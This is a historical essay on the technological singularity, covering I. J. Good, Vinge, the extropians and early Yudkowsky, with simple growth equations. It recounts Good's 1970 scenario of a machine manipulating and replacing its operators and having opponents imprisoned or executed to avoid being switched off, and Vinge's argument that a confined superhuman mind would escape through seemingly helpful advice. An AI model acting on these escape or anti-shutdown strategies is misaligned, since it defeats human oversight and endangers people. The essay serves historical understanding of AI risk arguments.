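# The Technological Singularity Idea and Its Influence on AI Safety Advocacy

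## What the singularity means and where the idea began

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history that would follow the arrival of intelligence greater than our own. In the best-known version, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, which does the same, and humans soon no longer decide what happens. The British statistician I. J. Good described this process in a 1958 lecture and later named it the "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the name "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s.

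Transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, discussed the singularity through the 1990s, mostly as something to look forward to. Some of them came to see it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Their concern gave rise to part of today's AI safety advocacy, the organised efforts to persuade researchers, donors and governments that advanced AI is dangerous and needs safeguards. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, explicitly links the two. It opens with Good's argument and gives the aim of the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It is harder to say how much of the wider movement is based on the idea, partly because people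 have used the word "singularity" to mean quite different things.

### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three schools of thought in a short essay on the institute's blog (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The accelerating change school, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so change comes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and came faster then than 5,000 years ago. People who expect the coming decades to resemble past ones will therefore expect too little change. The strong form of this view is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

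Humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for about a hundred thousand years, and human brains produced all the progress in that time. Vinge's event horizon idea holds that a future with smarter minds will differ in kind from anything before. The strong form adds that nobody can predict such a future at all, because predicting what a mind will do requires being at least as smart. For example, to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play at its level.

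Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the idea, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as fissions do in a critical mass of uranium. The process then reaches superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in practically every field, before physical limits stop it.

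Yudkowsky's essay argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, past the arrival of superhuman AI. This contradicts the event horizon claim because it predicts what superior minds will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, since progress made by such minds would not follow the old curve.

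These claims are largely independent. Technology could keep accelerating for centuries without any machine outthinking a person. Prediction could fail without acceleration or runaway self-improvement, because a single superhuman mind, built slowly and unable to improve itself, would still do things nobody foresaw. An intelligence explosion could start after decades of stagnation if somebody found the right design. The exception is that an explosion reaching superintelligence would also make the core claim of the event horizon true, because it would produce a mind superior to ours.

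Being unable to predict a smarter machine's individual actions does not imply the stronger claim that the future after the singularity is absolutely unpredictable. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still bet with some confidence that it will win, because he knows the program is designed to win at chess. This distinction matters for later AI safety advocacy, because campaigners who want engineers to give a machine the right aims must believe that those aims help predict outcomes. If the future were absolutely unpredictable, they would have little left to campaign for, except perhaps not building the machine.

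Looser uses of the term have added to the confusion. An old FAQ of the extropians, a libertarian-leaning transhumanist group, defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition. He was more annoyed by a vague newspaper version, which treated the singularity as a religion among nerds who expect some huge nerdy event.

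### When feedback becomes a runaway

Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion both rest on feedback, and a one-line equation shows how they differ:

dI/dt = r·I^a

Here I is the level of machine ability, t is time in years and r sets the overall pace. The exponent a stands for the returns: how strongly the ability already gained speeds up the next gain. If ability starts at I₀, then for any a other than 1 the solution is

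I(t) = [I₀^(1−a) + (1−a)·r·t]^(1/(1−a))

With a below 1, ability grows as a power of time. It never stops growing, but it falls behind any exponential. With a equal to 1 the solution is I₀·e^(rt), an ordinary exponential, which gets very large and is never infinite. With a above 1 the bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at a finite date,

T = 1 / [(a−1)·r·I₀^(a−1)]

and at that date I becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

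Take a = 2, a starting level of 1 and r = 0.1 a year. The solution is then I(t) = 1/(1 − 0.1t). Ability reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 and 8 after 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The same start and the same r give very different histories under other exponents:

| Years elapsed | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
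| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

Ability could not actually become infinite. Limits on energy, materials, the speed of light and the time it takes to build and test hardware would slow its growth well before year ten, and the equation would then no longer describe the process. The practical question is how far ability would rise before that happens.

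The threshold at a = 1 also does not separate slow growth from fast growth. With a = 1.1 and everything else unchanged, the blow-up comes after 100 years, while a plain exponential with r = 1 passes 22,000 in ten. Yudkowsky's fission analogy does not by itself imply a blow-up either. If every improvement triggers more than one successor but each round takes the same time, growth is exponential. A blow-up at a finite date requires shorter and shorter rounds, or a rising number of successors per improvement. His essay partly addresses this by supposing that research would move from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors, but a single jump in speed only raises r.

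A deeper difficulty is that intelligence has no natural unit, so the exponent a depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Anyone who wants to measure a, as several researchers have since tried to do, must first replace I with something countable.

### Before the explosion had a name

Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, but the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used it in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer who had died the year before. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The remark combines acceleration with a horizon, but it doesn't mention machines that design machines. It is also a single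 sentence of recollection, which is too little to treat as a theory.

Von Neumann came closer to the idea of an intelligence explosion in his work on automata. The timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (posted as lukeprog, 2012) includes lectures von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Von Neumann argued that below a critical level of complexity, an automaton can build only automata simpler than itself. Above that level, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Two years later, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. But von Neumann was discussing complexity and Turing was discussing machines that learn, and neither passage describes an intelligence designing a greater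 one.

Good, a Cambridge mathematician, had worked with Turing as a statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He combined these ideas in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, and IBM printed the text the following June. Most of Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, is a rather unenthusiastic assessment of the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network. On the last page of the text, Good argues that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners can use it to design a better one. He says that an "explosion" will then clearly occur, machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work.

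Good then named the two outcomes that people still argue about, Utopia and the extermination of the human race. He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He considered simulating intelligence on ordinary computers especially valuable because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt. Later writers call the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff", and in 1958 he was already recommending research that would slow it down. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to arrive, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it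 came within a century at all. That meant some time between about 1972 and 1989.

### The argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the most quoted version of the idea, came six years after the IBM report. It opens with a sentence that most people who quote it leave out: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

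He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could come up with one better than itself. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and people would soon be far less intelligent than their machines. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge built on this passage in 1993.

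Good dealt with two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. The second came from B. V. Bowden, a computing pioneer, who had said on British television that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be poor value, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money, though he gave no calculation to support that figure.

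The main step also has a gap. By definition the machine is better at design than its human designers, and the machine is the best thing they managed to design, so it can presumably design something better than itself. That gives one improvement, but the definition doesn't fix the size of later ones. If each gain were half as large as the one before, the improvements could go on forever and their total would never reach twice the first gain. The word "unquestionably" is justified only if, in the terms of the equation above, returns hold up. Most of the serious dispute since then has been about whether they do.

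Good's condition that the machine be docile is odd, because he expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. People would have to trust the explanation before they had control. He seems to have liked this order. In 1982, writing about ethical machines, he said that one could not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of philosophy. The scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* treats the docility clause as a hint of possible risk, but it is more than a hint, since Good had already written of extermination in 1959.

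Good was also unsure whether the machine would be worth having. One estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he warned that "the sign is uncertain", because humanity might become redundant. He also wondered whether such a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle it once it was obsolete.

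He forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, but none did. His description of the machine has held up better. He envisaged a very large, massively parallel artificial neural network that learned partly by positive and negative reinforcement and was highly capable with language.

### From a proposed association to "extinction"

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, soon made a similar argument. In 1966 he wrote that once programs have a genuine capacity for self-improvement "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". As the machine improved both itself and its model of itself, he expected to see the phenomena we call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. Good's loop starts with a machine that already surpasses every human, but Minsky's starts with a less capable program that can improve itself and becomes intelligent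 in the process. This is closer to what people now call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again expected the machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He wrote that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. AI safety advocates still argue this way, from a modest probability and very high stakes. Nobody founded such an association until the 1990s at the earliest.

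The paper also answers those who would simply switch the machine off, in a passage that lukeprog reproduced at length. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, see that they were well paid, and favour older men who did not fear for their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. He was calmer about extinction than his successors would be. He reckoned that a world of unconscious machines with no people left would have zero utility, and he preferred that to a society in which most people live in misery and a few in luxury, which he thought would have negative utility.

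Good later turned against the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, he wrote a biographical note in the third person. He recalled writing the sentence during the Cold War and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition meant that we could not prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." The note was not read aloud at the ceremony, but after Good's death his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, printed the passage.

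This account rests on one document and one reporter, Barrat, who shares the pessimism he found in it. But he quotes the note directly and explains how he obtained it, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. He does make Good's change of mind look sharper than it was, because he had always grouped Good with the optimists. Good had written of extermination in 1959 and of executed Luddites in 1970, so he had never been a simple optimist. The passage also does not retract the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good had instead lost hope that anyone could insist on a docile machine while rival nations were racing to build one.

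## Vernor Vinge names the singularity, 1983 to 1993

By the time Good wrote that international competition would keep people from holding the machines back, Vernor Vinge had been making much the same argument for five years. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He also wrote science fiction, which won him several Hugo Awards and led him to the idea of the singularity.

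### A future nobody could write

Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology might do. When Vinge extrapolated the trends in computing, he arrived at minds smarter than his own, and he couldn't write a credible story about them because he would have had to work out their thoughts himself. Writers had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations placed it in the near future, and even an empire confined to one solar system seemed to belong to beings unlike us.

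Vinge recalled in 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that things would be very different soon after anyone built a machine with human-level intelligence. People would no longer supply the creative impetus, so what came next would be in some sense unknowable. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints his recollection in its entry *Singularity*.

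Vinge first published the idea in a 900-word opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Physicists' equations break down at that point, and no signal from it can reach an outside observer. The comparison is therefore about the failure of prediction and doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge also advised other writers that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to understand the world.

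His own novels use other devices. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people who travelled forward in time in stasis fields find that the rest of humanity has vanished, and argue about whether it died out or became something else. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics limit intelligence in some regions of the galaxy, so recognisable people can have adventures there while superhuman minds live elsewhere. Vinge (2013) admits in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of his best-known paper with his 2003 comments, that science-fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots.

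### Four routes and a date

Vinge wrote that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), for Vision-21, a symposium on far-future technology that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held near Cleveland in March 1993. He begins by predicting that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

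Vinge saw four ways to get there:

- Researchers could build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, along with its users, could "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

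Vinge was also more confident because there were several routes, any one of which would be enough. But the routes are not independent, since all four would be set back if hardware stopped improving. He noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in 2003 he added that the fourth does too, indirectly.

His date also came from hardware. Computers had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and "based largely on this trend" he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His prediction covered the creation of a superhuman intelligence by any of the four routes, and he attached no probability to the window. In 2003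 he still thought the window was reasonable.

Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, disagreed widely about how much computing power the brain has. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak.

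Moravec's range is close to Vinge's window, though Vinge did not explain how he had arrived at his dates. He also expected the software to need many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware matched the brain near the end of Moravec's range, AI would arrive after Vinge's window, and his dates would hold only if one of the other routes succeeded in time.

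### What would prevent a singularity

Unlike Good, who had called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, Vinge described what a world without one would look like. He named the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human understanding involves something no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. Vinge thought there might never be a singularity if either critic was right, or if neurons were as powerful as the second minority at the workshop suspected.

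Searle's argument seems the weakest of these obstacles, because it concerns whether a machine understands anything, and the runaway requires only a machine that is good at designing machines. Vinge tended to treat understanding and design ability as one question, which is why he wrote so often of computers waking up.

In the neuron argument, a thousandfold gap would take about ten doublings to close, or 15 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. The pessimists' gap, a factor of ten billion, would take about 33 doublings, or 50 years, so it would close in the early 2040s and the singularity would come late. Vinge also thought it might not come at all. Hardware was becoming so complex that engineers would have to automate more and more of the design work, and if they could not, performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. The hardware trend behind his forecast therefore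 depended partly on machines taking over some of the engineers' thinking.

In that world people would have very powerful computers, and no machine would ever become conscious. They would probably see it as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted such an ending in 1969, though he had also said that transhuman intelligence would overturn his forecast.

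By 2003 Vinge thought he had left out the strongest argument against a singularity, which was that people might build the hardware and never manage to organise it. He offered a half-joking law, according to which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware:

E = k · log H

Here E is software effectiveness, H is hardware effectiveness and k is a constant. Each doubling of H adds the same fixed amount, k · log 2, to E. If hardware doubles every two years, software improves at a constant rate, and the exponential hardware growth behind the forecast produces no runaway. Vinge advised readers to watch how well people coped with large software projects and how far they got applying ideas from biology to massively parallel systems.

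### Why progress would speed up

Vinge argued for the runaway in two steps. First, he claimed that progress will be much faster when an intelligence greater than ours drives it. Second, he saw "no reason" why that progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter timescale. The second step would supply the ever shorter rounds that a blow-up needs, but Vinge only asserted it, so his paper does little to close the gap in Good's argument.

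He supported the first step with an analogy from evolution. Animals can adapt and invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, for example by imagining whether a branch will hold their weight before they step onto it. Vinge estimated that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. He thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left the lower animals.

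The analogy shows that a new way of searching for solutions can be vastly faster than an old one. But it is a single precedent, and it describes only one jump. Humans have run simulations in their heads for a very long time without making their brains much better as a result, so the analogy gives little evidence about whether the next jump would lead to another.

Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and probably a surprise even to the researchers who set it off. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He could describe what would happen a month or a day later only by analogy, mainly to the rise of humankind. As early signs, he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a small and shrinking elite, and radical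 ideas to become commonplace faster. He recalled that new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture when he started writing. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

Vinge thought that von Neumann, in the conversation Ulam recalled, had meant only ordinary progress. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the defining feature of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would only get a glut of technology that they never properly absorbed.

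### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different quality, which he found hard to describe. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight, but thought that rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

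Speed alone would matter a good deal. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people in charge of it. If they took a minute to answer a question, the mind would wait almost two years for the reply. During their eight-hour working day, it would have about 900 years to think. Vinge suspected that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for the mind itself.

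This distinction also helps explain why superintelligent characters are hard to write. A novelist can imitate a fast mind by spending a month working out what a character says in a minute, but that method doesn't work for a mind that is better in kind. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak version, and that the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong one.

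His guesses were unsettling even for the case where everything went well and people became their own successors, able to live as long as they liked. A mind that stayed the same size would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so it would have to grow, and eventually it might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for the magazine *Wired*, Kelly (1995) pressed him on whether this was a kind of death. Vinge compared the self to a thimble of dark dye tipped into a bathtub. The water is still pretty blue, but then the time comes to expand again. In the 1993 paper he added that strongly superhuman minds would be able to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil.

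Vinge also called this future unknowable. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of early forecasts about the Internet, preserves the shortest version of his claim, also from the *Wired* interview. He said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to suppose that machines smarter than any human will follow, and that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, this strong form of the event horizon claim would rule out most of the second half of his own paper. In practice he seems to have held a weaker view, that analogies may tell us roughly what kind of future to expect although nobody can predict it in detail.

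### Why he expected safeguards to fail

Vinge admired Good's argument but thought Good had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". He wrote that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

Vinge did not believe anyone could prevent the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". This is the paper's most sweeping claim, and he gave little evidence for it. The only specific ban he mentioned was the fictional prohibition on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he did not discuss whether governments had ever managed to hold back a dangerous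 technology.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligences were coming and threatened the human status quo. But he argued that people could confine them, or build rules into them, and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge rejected both proposals in general terms. Against confinement, he asked readers to imagine a weak form of superhumanity, in which they were locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, given years of subjective time, would find a way out, probably by giving advice that the masters found helpful.

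Vinge objected to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, on economic grounds. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. This argument depends on his view of bans, because rules that bound every developer would put none of them at a disadvantage, and Vinge had already ruled out that kind of agreement. His argument about confinement doesn't depend on competition, because it applies even to a single laboratory with no rivals.

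Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, the result could be "pretty bad". The physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and he was not sure that it was the most frightening. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds of about human ability, and they might serve as components in larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like us, but so single-minded that a person like that in our time would end up in a mental hospital. Vinge remembered Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that one should treat one's inferiors as one would like to be treated by one's superiors. He liked the rule, but he couldn't find where Good had written it, and he admitted that the benefit of following it was hard to state in terms of game theory.

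Vinge argued that the singularity was inevitable, but that people might still make it less harmful, because they would set the initial conditions and small actions could have large effects. The difficulty was knowing which actions were the right ones. In 2003 he added that foresight might matter much more in a slow takeoff, lasting decades or longer, than in one that took a few hundred hours. The worst case he could think of was a fast takeoff at the end of an arms race between two nations.

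### Making people smarter instead

Vinge suggested only one nudge that might help, "intelligence amplification", by which he meant raising human ability through computers, networks and closer connections between people and machines. He thought this was already happening, though most of the people developing it hadn't noticed. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

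Amplifying human intelligence also looked easier to Vinge than building AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on our existing abilities ought to take less work than finding out what we are and then constructing a machine that is all of that. Vinge listed projects that he considered more important than they looked. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, hoping this would encourage research as computer entries had done for AI. He wanted software that would let a group work as a "combination organism", and decision aids that the user could guide as well as consult. He thought a brain link carrying only 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to work through menus. The Internet was advancing faster than anything else on the list, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first.

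He had hoped that some of these projects would prove clearly safer. If people became the superhuman minds themselves, they would take part in the change, and their knowledge of where they came from might temper any injustice that followed. After reviewing his list, he was no longer convinced. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself added that humans had evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and that an amplified human would keep this instinct, whereas a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. Even an Internet that woke up together with all of humanity could be a nightmare. In the end he was sure only that people should consider these projects, because they might provide more options.

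### Premises without a programme

Most of what AI safety campaigners would later tell donors and governments is already in this paper. Vinge wrote that superhuman machines may arrive within decades and with little warning, that they won't be tools, that they could cause human extinction, that rivalry makes restraint difficult, and that what people do beforehand can still affect the outcome. Unlike Good, who had suggested an association in 1970, Vinge proposed no organisation to act on these concerns. He also proposed no research into making AI safe, and he wrote explicitly that he did not want AI research to receive less money. The projects he recommended were meant to move humanity towards the singularity by another path.

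The notes of Vinge's own workshop in Ohio, published in NASA's proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), are about sculptors who design with computers and whether the general public would get access to the Internet. The danger did come up in the closing panel, which Vinge shared with Moravec and two other speakers. Moravec predicted that fully automated companies would compete with one another and pay taxes to support a retired humanity. Vinge remarked that Moravec had not said the companies would be competing against humans. Moravec replied, "No, we are out of the game."

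Carol Stoker, a NASA planetary scientist, asked whether people really wanted to live in a world where, in fifty years, their machines had put them out of business. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, said that people would always invent new tasks for themselves, and that in any case there was a competition to get to the place she didn't want to go. Moravec thought the machines might give people back the free time of hunter-gatherers. The moderator then asked each speaker which technological advance they most wanted, and Vinge chose a cheap way to get cargo into low Earth orbit.

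## The extropians and the first singularity activists, 1988 to 2000

By the time Vinge spoke in Ohio, a group of transhumanists that had started in Los Angeles had been discussing such futures for about five years. They called themselves extropians, and most of them saw the singularity as one exciting prospect among several. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined their mailing list as a teenager, made it a cause between 1996 and 2000. He wanted people to bring the singularity about as soon as possible.

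### What the extropians believed

Max More, a philosophy graduate from Britain, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. He and Tom Bell, who also went by the name Tom Morrow, founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and its email list opened a year later, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians wanted to increase it.

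*The Subculture*, an account of the extropian scene, describes a small community that grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. Members greeted each other with a handshake that ended with both arms stretched upwards, to signify that the sky was the limit. Some came to events dressed as space colonists, and several took new names.

The Extropy Institute's 1997 mission statement listed "Boundless Improvement", "Self-Transformation" and "Dynamic Optimism" among its values. Extropians regarded death as a technical problem. The Observer (1995) reported that More had been the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organisation that preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

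The institute's values also included "Spontaneous Order", the idea that free individuals can produce a workable society without central direction. The group distrusted government from the start. The second issue of the magazine carried a piece by John Hospers, the US Libertarian Party's first presidential candidate. Yudkowsky later traced his own movement to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which would replace the state with markets. People with these views were unlikely to ask a government to slow AI.

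The extropians shared interests and writers with the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had co-founded in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine's 17 issues, lists an early nanotechnology news column and articles by two nanotechnology researchers, six by J. Storrs Hall and two by Ralph Merkle. In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his AI design paper in time for a Foresight gathering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. People in both groups hoped that nanotechnology could repair frozen bodies cell by cell, but feared that it might also make weapons that could kill everyone. This fear became one of the main arguments for hurrying AI.

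In 1997 the Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick published *The Spike*, one of the first books about the singularity for general readers. The title refers to the point where the curve of technological progress becomes almost vertical.

### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky found the idea in a library copy of Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. In a 1998 post to the Extropians list, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled reading that human history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

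A few months later, on 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told the list that he had published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". His announcement, Yudkowsky (1996), *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, described the essay as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. It also offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

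The essay's best-known passage is an illustration, which the blogger Laurel Papworth quoted from a later version in Papworth (2005), *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers need two years of work to double it. Now suppose that the researchers are themselves AIs running on those computers. They still need two years of work, as they experience it, for each doubling. But after the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes only one calendar year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The total is

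2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Time since AIs matched humans | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | about a million times |

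These speeds lie on the curve 1/(1 − t/4), which is the earlier growth equation with a = 2 and r = 0.25. Human researchers who double computing speed at a steady rate produce ordinary exponential growth, with a = 1. When the researchers run on the hardware they improve, speed multiplies the pace a second time, which raises a to 2. The four-year figure also assumes that the AIs wait for each full doubling before they upgrade. If they moved to faster hardware continuously, the total would be 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

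The weak point is the assumption that every doubling takes two years of work. By the twentieth doubling, the AIs would have two minutes to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips, and thinking faster does not make a chip factory run faster. The version that Papworth quoted also gave a date of 2021, based on computing speeds at the time, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Yudkowsky added that he would like to do it sooner.

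Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list, had attacked the argument before Yudkowsky announced the essay. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling every two years. He said that memory was hardly getting faster and that bloated software was using up the gains, so his new machine took longer to start than one from two generations earlier. He estimated that a 1996 workstation could simulate only about 100 simplified neurons in real time. He also objected that a mathematical singularity is different from a technological one, which he considered a fuzzy picture of a future too different to predict. Leitl was too pessimistic about hardware, which kept improving quickly for years. But he was right about the word, because the argument that adds up ever-shorter doubling times depends on a quantity going to infinity, and Vinge's argument does not.

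### "Singularity-worship"

Yudkowsky wanted to spread the idea as well as explain it. At the end of November he asked the list to help him write a form letter that would outline it briefly and attractively. When another member raised points about the idea itself, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, replied that he wasn't asking for a discussion of the issues. He wanted the letter to mention extropians only if necessary, because he was selling the singularity and "not the cult phenomenon". A poster using the name Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted this remark in a message also titled *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, and suggested that "singularity" was a poetic term, about as accurate as "sunrise".

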